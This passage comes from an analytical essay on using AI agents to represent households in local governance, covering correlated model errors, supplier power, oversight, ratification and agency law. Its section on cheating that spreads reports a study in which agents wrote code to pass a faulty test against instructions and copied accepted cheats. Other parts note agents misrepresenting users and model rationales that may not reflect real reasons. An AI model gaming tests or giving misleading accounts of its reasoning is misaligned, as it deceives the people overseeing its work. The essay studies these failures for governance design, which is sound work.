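Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. In a model that Karge describes, each voter copies a common source with probability π and otherwise judges alone. If the source is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². For the same 101 voters, this gives:

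| Chance that a voter copies the source | Correlation between votes | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 98% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 91% |
| 20% | 0.04 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 100% | 1 | 60% |

A correlation of only 0.04 removes well over half the gain from having 101 voters, and one of 0.25 removes practically all of it.

Models from different companies have errors that are much more correlated than that. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391 on the main set of questions. The number of independent votes that k such models are worth is

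k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

where r is the average correlation. For the nine models this is 2.18, and no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, when independent errors would have given about 94%. The best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of questions.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the group's best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84.3% of answers right, while the best of them got 90.5% alone. When several models were wrong about the same question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds that correlated errors can change how large a majority a committee should require.

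Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a user can't tell from a panel's unanimity whether its members are all correct or all wrong. So if 100 agents running on one model agree that the level crossings are unnecessary, their agreement should not reassure the six tenants who need them.

The jury theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer. There may be no correct answer to which street plan is best, but there usually is one to what a particular household wants. When agents guess what households want, random mistakes tend to cancel out, but mistakes that come from a shared model's default add up. Suppose 45 households support closing the street in the evening and 55 oppose it. The agents know the views of 80 households, 36 in favour and 44 against, and must guess the other 20. If the guesses are random,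 about ten go each way and the closure loses by roughly 54 to 46. If all the agents run on a model that leans towards closing streets, all 20 guesses may be in favour, and the closure passes by 56 to 44.

Mixing models may help when agents deliberate. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models discuss problems such as estimating the number of disks in a jar. Groups with one model from each of three companies answered more accurately after discussion, while groups of three copies of one model did not improve. The best model still beat the mixed group on several tasks, but the best model varied by task. Mixing therefore protects an estate that doesn't know which model to trust. It also makes the agents' bargaining skills unequal again, so it is safer for checking facts than for negotiating.

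### Cheating that spreads

Different agents can also start to behave alike because they read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that honest code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade code written only to pass the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke this rule. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work.

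Rejecting cheats didn't stop other agents from copying them. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped, but much less once the system had accepted a cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. However, none of the agents in these networks cheated on the next problem. Behaviour varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

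All of these were programming tasks, and agents couldn't pass the test honestly, which gave them an unusually strong reason to cheat, so an estate's agents might behave differently. But the experiments suggest that if one agent exaggerates its household's needs and the others see that it worked, they may copy it. The estate should therefore check claims before it shows them to other agents, since a later correction may not stop them from copying the exaggeration.

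### The supplier's power over every agent

A company that runs all 100 agents can influence the estate without having a vote. It can change what the agents assume about silent households by releasing an update the night before a decision. It holds both sides' interviews, including the red lines that each side wants to hide from the other. It could also cut off the service during a negotiation. Even if the company is honest, an outsider who finds a message that tricks one agent can probably use it on all of them.

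The estate can measure some of this risk by giving the same interviews to a second company's model and comparing the votes. If a different plan wins, the decision depends on the choice of supplier, and the estate should ask the affected households directly. If the same plan wins, that is only mildly reassuring, because models from different companies share many errors.

An agent controlled by its user would offer stronger protection. A platform's agent has to serve the company's interests as well as the user's, and the company can watch and restrict what the user does with it. A user-controlled agent would work only for its owner, who could read its instructions, store its memory locally and switch suppliers without starting again. Such agents could also help people act together against a landlord or large company that none of them could take on alone.

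This is a worthwhile goal, and models with downloadable weights make it more realistic. But users can switch only if there are several good suppliers, and the history of online platforms suggests that a few large companies will take over unless governments protect competition. Owning an agent also doesn't give a household control over the model inside it. If 100 households each own their agent but all choose the same popular model, their agents still have the same defaults and weaknesses.

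Free choice also lets richer households buy stronger agents. The estate could offer a short list of models that it has tested on bargaining and representing households, and pay for the same amount of computing for each household. A household could then leave a supplier it distrusts, and its influence wouldn't depend on which agent it could afford.

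## How members correct, ratify or dismiss

A household that has picked a good supplier still needs a way to stop its agent when the agent makes a mistake. The household can approve the agent's mandate beforehand, watch it work, veto a move, correct its record, ratify the result or dismiss the agent. All of these take time, and many people use an agent because they have little time.

### Approving the mandate

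A shopkeeper needs to read the whole mandate before approving it, but even a clear mandate can produce surprising votes. In *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, Koster, Kaltenböck and Bos describe this problem at Proxywise AI, which two of them founded. Its software applies investors' written policies to company ballots, and two large investors tried it in 2026 alongside their usual process. The software sometimes favoured shareholder proposals more than an investor's past votes would suggest, often because the policy used broad language. Adding examples and testing the software on past votes helped correct this. The estate could likewise show each household how its agent would have voted on the last ten local decisions.

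Approval also fails if whoever runs the agents later uses the authority for something else. This happened at Arbitrum, a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). Members of a DAO vote online with digital tokens, usually in proportion to how many they hold. In September 2024 Arbitrum's members lent the voting power of 7 million tokens to Event Horizon, a project that promised to give people with few tokens a say. Shreves reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* that the project attracted only 10 to 15 voters per proposal, against a target of 2,625 participants. Event Horizon then switched to AI agents, which cast 80 to 90 votes per proposal. This made participation look higher, but the members had asked for more people to take part.

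In May 2025 another participant, L2BEAT, asked the members in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* to approve the switch and decide how much voting power the agents should keep. L2BEAT liked the idea of AI agents but objected that the original plan hadn't covered them. Event Horizon supported the proposal, and the members cut its voting power to 100,000 tokens, according to an update in the *[RFC] Proposal* thread.

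### Watching the agent and stopping a move

To monitor its agent, a household needs a list of what the agent has said, offered and voted for. If the agent takes part in 50 deliberations a month and each takes 5 minutes to review, the household spends just over four hours a month on review, enough time to attend two long meetings itself.

Checking a random sample is quicker. Suppose the agent misrepresents the household in five of the month's 50 deliberations. If the household checks five at random, which takes 25 minutes, it has about a 42% chance of finding at least one mistake that month, and about an 81% chance over three such months. Sampling is a fair way to learn that an agent is unreliable, but it will miss most of the mistakes.

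The software can also select which votes a person reviews. Proxywise sends votes to a person when the policy is ambiguous or information is missing, and Koster and colleagues estimate that about 10% of votes need human judgement. But if an agent wrongly represents a shopkeeper as wanting trees, it won't flag a vote on trees as ambiguous. The household should therefore check a few random items as well as those the software selects.

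A household can veto a concession only if it sees the concession before it takes effect and knows the deadline. If the agent speaks for one household, that household can replace its vote. An agent for all 40 tenants is harder to stop fairly. If any tenant can block a concession, one person can prevent every deal, but if blocking takes a majority, the six tenants who need level crossings can't protect those crossings on their own. The association could let any five tenants pause a concession for two days while they explain their objection to the others. If the agent asks about everything, people start to approve without reading, and pauses stop working.

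Timing also matters, because an agent that votes at the last minute leaves nobody time to object. *Cybergov V0* describes a system in which three language models jointly vote on spending proposals at Polkadot, a blockchain network, with voting power lent by the Web3 Foundation. Anyone can publicly ask for a new vote if the models seem to have made a mistake. One forum member suggested that the system vote about two days after a proposal appears, so that people could spot errors early.

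### Correcting the record

Habermolt, the platform where agents deliberate for absent users, made correction easy. Users could edit their agent's notes, opinions, rankings and proposed statements at any time. Each week the platform emailed them about the recent action that seemed to a language model most likely to misrepresent them, with a link for correcting it. Yet Low and colleagues report that of the 91 users whose agents had ever submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one.

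The other 83 users may have been satisfied, or they may not have cared, since little was at stake in a Habermolt discussion. But many of the opinions were nearly identical, so it is hard to believe that all 83 had read theirs and found nothing to change. The model behind the emails judged each action against the agent's notes on the user, so it couldn't detect mistakes in the notes themselves.

Low and colleagues also examined 12 exchanges in which users told their agent what it had got wrong. Some users softened a claim that was too strong, for example by changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a position that the agent had left out. One user couldn't understand the opinion written in their name and asked for something simpler. Nine exchanges ended with a saved revision, though in two the user had to rewrite substantial parts by hand. In the other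 three the user gave up. One of those users had pointed out that central planning failed in the Soviet Union, and the agent conceded this in its new draft but still argued for a world government.

Corrections to an agent's notes changed its future opinions but not its past ones. Suppose an agent noted in January that a shopkeeper wants less traffic, when the shopkeeper wants better access for deliveries. If the shopkeeper corrected the note in June, five months of wrong opinions would remain unless the shopkeeper found and fixed each one. This takes longer the more active the agent has been.

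Low and colleagues suggest dividing an agent's notes into separate entries and linking each entry to the opinions it influenced. They also suggest asking users whether the agent made a mistake or the user has changed their mind, a distinction Habermolt couldn't make. The estate would need to know which had happened, because a mistake should be corrected wherever it appears, whereas a change of mind doesn't make last month's opinion wrong.

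### Whether silence is consent

When most people never correct an agent, it acts largely on the basis that they haven't objected. Event Horizon planned to rely on this in its "Emperor-Consul" design, described in *Event Horizon Updates*. A member tells an agent what they broadly want, and the agent represents them "until told otherwise" while sending reports of its votes.

How a group treats silence can decide the result. Suppose the estate sends a draft agreement to all 100 households. Eight accept it, ten reject it and 82 don't reply.

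| Rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Silence means yes | 90 to 10 | Accepted |
| Only replies count | 8 to 10 | Rejected |
| More than half of all households must say yes | 8 out of 100 | Rejected |

Silence is evidence of consent only if people knew about the decision, understood it, and could have refused in time without much effort or fear. A tenant who expects the landlord to punish objections hasn't agreed by keeping quiet. Silence should also count for less when the stakes are higher. A household that ignores three notices about a new bench probably doesn't mind the bench, but a shopkeeper shouldn't lose a loading bay because they missed an email.

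The estate could also find out what the silence means by phoning ten of the 82 households at random and asking whether they had read the draft and what they thought of it. If seven had never opened it, the estate could not defend counting all 82 as supporters. For routine questions, silence could reasonably extend an agent's authority for a few months, but after that the household should have to renew it.

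### What an audit trail must record

When a shopkeeper finds that the agent has given up the loading bay, the first thing to ask is which instruction allowed it. To answer that, the agent's log must contain:

1. the shopkeeper's instruction in the original words, with its date and any later changes;
2. the agent's interpretation of the instruction;
3. the offers the agent made and received, including those that failed;
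4. the permission it relied on when it made the concession;
5. the name of any person who approved or overrode the decision, and their reasons;
6. the model, prompt and software version that produced the decision.

The log must link these items, because the shopkeeper couldn't tell from a folder of transcripts which of 30 instructions the agent was applying. In the simulated Flemish coalition talks, more than a quarter of the provisions had no source in any party's manifesto, and links like these would have exposed them. Proxywise already keeps part of such a log for each share vote, recording the policy rule it applied, the evidence quoted word for word, and the reasons for any human override. The *Governance Integrity Framework for Delegated Systems*, a proposal to Polkadot's members, would also require delegates to disclose every person, organisation and AI involved in a decision and what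 each contributed.

Members also need to know that nobody has altered the log. Cybergov publishes its models' inputs and written reasoning, and stores a digital fingerprint of these files with each vote. If anyone changes a file later, the fingerprint no longer matches. The developer admits that someone could still feed the models false information but argues that others could detect it. The system abstains when a proposal relies heavily on outside documents, because somebody could edit those after the vote.

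A fingerprint proves what the models read and wrote, but it can't prove that their stated reasons were the real ones. In one rationale published by CYBERGOV, a model said it abstained because the proposal was only a correction notice that asked for no money. Anyone can check whether the notice asked for money, but not whether that was why the model abstained. An explanation requested afterwards is even less reliable. Revel and Pénigaud point out that language models invent things and adapt their answers to how a question is worded, so a model's account of how individual opinions led to a result would be precarious. The agent should therefore name the instruction when it makes the concession, and separate software should check that the instruction exists.

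To keep its limits private, each household should see only its own log, and an independent auditor could compare the rest.

### Three ways to ratify

Members who vote on a draft agreement need to see the full text, what their own agent conceded and what will happen if they refuse. They should usually vote on the agreement as a whole. If the owners agreed to support a loading bay in exchange for a private car park, a vote on each clause would let them keep the car park and reject the loading bay. But members should be able to send the draft back with reasons, because the agents can't tell from a bare refusal what to change.

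The estate could ask every household, draw 20 by lot, or elect a committee of five. If reading the draft takes an hour, the three methods compare like this:

| Who ratifies | Total reading time | What happens to the six tenants who need level crossings |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 households | 100 hours | All six can vote, but the others can outvote them |
| 20 households drawn by lot | 20 hours | There is a 25% chance that none of them is chosen |
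| An elected committee of five | 5 hours | They depend on a committee member taking up their cause |

A vote of all the members gives the result the strongest authority if they take part. In Arbitrum's vote on Event Horizon, token holders voted with only a little over 3% of the eligible tokens. *A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation* cites earlier work which found that only 1% of DAO users vote frequently. When turnout is this low, a small and possibly unrepresentative minority can approve what the agents did on behalf of everyone else.

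A random sample can give each draft more attention, and it suits large groups. A true random sample of 1,000 people measures support to within about 3 percentage points, whether a city has a hundred thousand residents or ten million. But Revel and Pénigaud report that typically only 8% to 13% of those invited to citizens' assemblies accept, so organisers may have to invite around 1,000 people to fill 100 places. Those who accept may differ from those who don't, even if the organisers match them by age and income. People outside the sample also haven't agreed to anything, unless they earlier accepted a rule that lets a sample decide.

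A committee takes the least time and gains experience, so it might notice that one supplier's agents keep making the same mistake. But it is another set of representatives that somebody has to watch, and the group's members can't hold it to account if they don't know who is on it. At NEAR, another blockchain network, House of Stake describes a plan for an elected committee to review proposals before a vote, while a Security Council has a final veto. A critic in *[Blog] NEAR Governance Watchfrog* complained that the screening committee's membership was opaque and reportedly included two unnamed people linked to the NEAR Foundation.

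All 100 households can and should vote on something as important as the street plan. A city with hundreds of minor agreements a year could use random samples of residents, as long as a modest number of residents could demand a full vote on any agreement. A committee would be more useful for inspecting the logs than for consenting on everyone's behalf.

### Dismissing the agent

The power to remove a representative is central to Pitkin's formalistic view of representation, and it should be easy to exercise when the representative is software. To dismiss its agent, a household needs an off switch, a copy of the agent's notes to give to a replacement, and a list of promises the agent has made. It must also tell the other agents, which might otherwise keep relying on the old one. Similarly, Lawpath's *How to Appoint a Company Proxy* explains that under Australian company law, a shareholder who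 wants to cancel a human proxy must tell the company in writing before the meeting, or the proxy's vote can still count. Dismissal doesn't undo deals the agent has already made, so the mandate should specify which ones still bind the household.

Dismissal can fail because the group has come to depend on the agent. When Arbitrum's members discussed cutting Event Horizon's voting power, one delegate who was neutral to negative about AI agents still wanted it to keep all 7 million tokens. The organisation was struggling to reach its quorum, the minimum participation for a valid vote, and planned to lower it from 5% to 4.5%. The delegate calculated that losing the agents' votes would cancel about a quarter of the benefit of lowering the quorum. The members cut Event Horizon's voting power anyway, but a group that relies more heavily on agents might not dare to. Leaving agents' votes out of the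 quorum from the start would be safer.

An end date also helps, because the agent's role then ends unless somebody acts to extend it. Shreves credits Arbitrum's one-year limit with forcing members to choose deliberately, and they didn't renew the arrangement when it expired around September 2025.

### What the law says

In law, an agent is usually a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law quoted in Desai (2026), defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to let another act on their behalf and under their control. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, AI agents probably won't count as legal persons, because they can't pay damages or appear in court.

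A household can still be bound by what its software agrees to. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* explains that courts can hold a person to a transaction without deciding whether the machine has intentions or legal personhood. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national laws. The model law covers systems that act without human review, and includes articles on who is responsible for their actions and what happens when those actions are unexpected. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets people cancel some transactions made by software if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, even their own, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. That is a good principle for AI representatives too, though reversing a vote after street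 construction has begun is much harder than reversing a purchase.

The law on proxy voting is more restrictive. Lawpath writes that Australia's Corporations Act lets a shareholder appoint "an individual or body corporate" as a proxy. Colorado's statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets shareholders make the appointment electronically but refers to the "person who will be the holder of the proxy". Under this wording, a shareholder can't appoint a language model, but could appoint a person or company that votes as the model recommends.

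Large investors are moving towards that arrangement. Reuters reported in *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026) that the firm had decided to stop using outside voting advisers in the United States. An internal AI platform called Proxy IQ now does much of their work. It analyses data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*.

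Agency law assumes that the principal controls the agent, and AI complicates that assumption too. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* argues that developers keep a strong and partly hidden influence over agents that are supposed to act for their users, and that existing agency law can't deal with this. Lee, who wrote the paper, would adapt the law rather than abandon it. In the meantime, the estate's own rules should specify whose vote an agent is casting, who pays for its mistakes and when a household can withdraw a vote.

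### Advice or binding decisions

Revel and Pénigaud would limit AI systems to advice, because people can't interpret how a model reached a decision, verify that it treated them equally or hold it responsible. They also warn that as the systems improve, fewer people will feel qualified to disagree with one that seems cleverer than they are, so approval that was supposed to be conditional will become blind deference.

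Their argument is strongest against a model that reads everyone's opinions and announces a collective decision. It is weaker against 100 separate agents whose votes anyone can count, because each household has one vote and the rule is public. Even then, nobody can fully inspect how each agent interpreted its household. A good log and the chance to replace the agent's vote reduce that problem but don't remove it.

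Restricting agents to advice also has drawbacks. If people must decide everything themselves, agents save them little time. If people approve whatever the agents recommend, the advice is in effect binding. JPMorgan's portfolio managers keep the final say, but they can hardly examine thousands of meetings closely, so they will probably vote as recommended in many cases. An agent with limited power to make binding decisions may be easier to control than one whose advice people approve without reading.

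Letting agents make binding decisions therefore seems reasonable when the stakes are low, the decision is easy to reverse and members can leave. For example, the estate's agents might set the hours of a weekly market, and the households could change those hours the next month. Arbitrum's members added another safeguard by reducing the agents' voting power to an amount that L2BEAT considered too small to swing a vote decisively. A group can also test agents before giving them any power. *DAO-AI* (2025) evaluated an AI decision-maker on 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs without casting live votes.

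Each of these conditions is harder to meet than it looks. A bench may matter little to most households but block the pavement for a neighbour in a wheelchair, so any household should be able to move a question from the agents to a human vote. Decisions that could each be reversed can also do lasting damage together. For example, ten small cuts to a shop's delivery hours might force it to close before anyone reviews them.

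Leaving is the hardest condition to meet on an estate, because a tenant who dislikes the street would have to move home, while a shareholder who dislikes a company's decisions can sell the shares. Dismissing the agent doesn't help much if the other 99 agents can still bind the tenant. The tenant needs the right to take part in person, with enough time to keep up.

The street plan doesn't meet these conditions. It affects people's homes and livelihoods, rebuilding the street would be expensive, and nobody can easily avoid the result. The households themselves should vote on the options, though the agents can draft and debate them.
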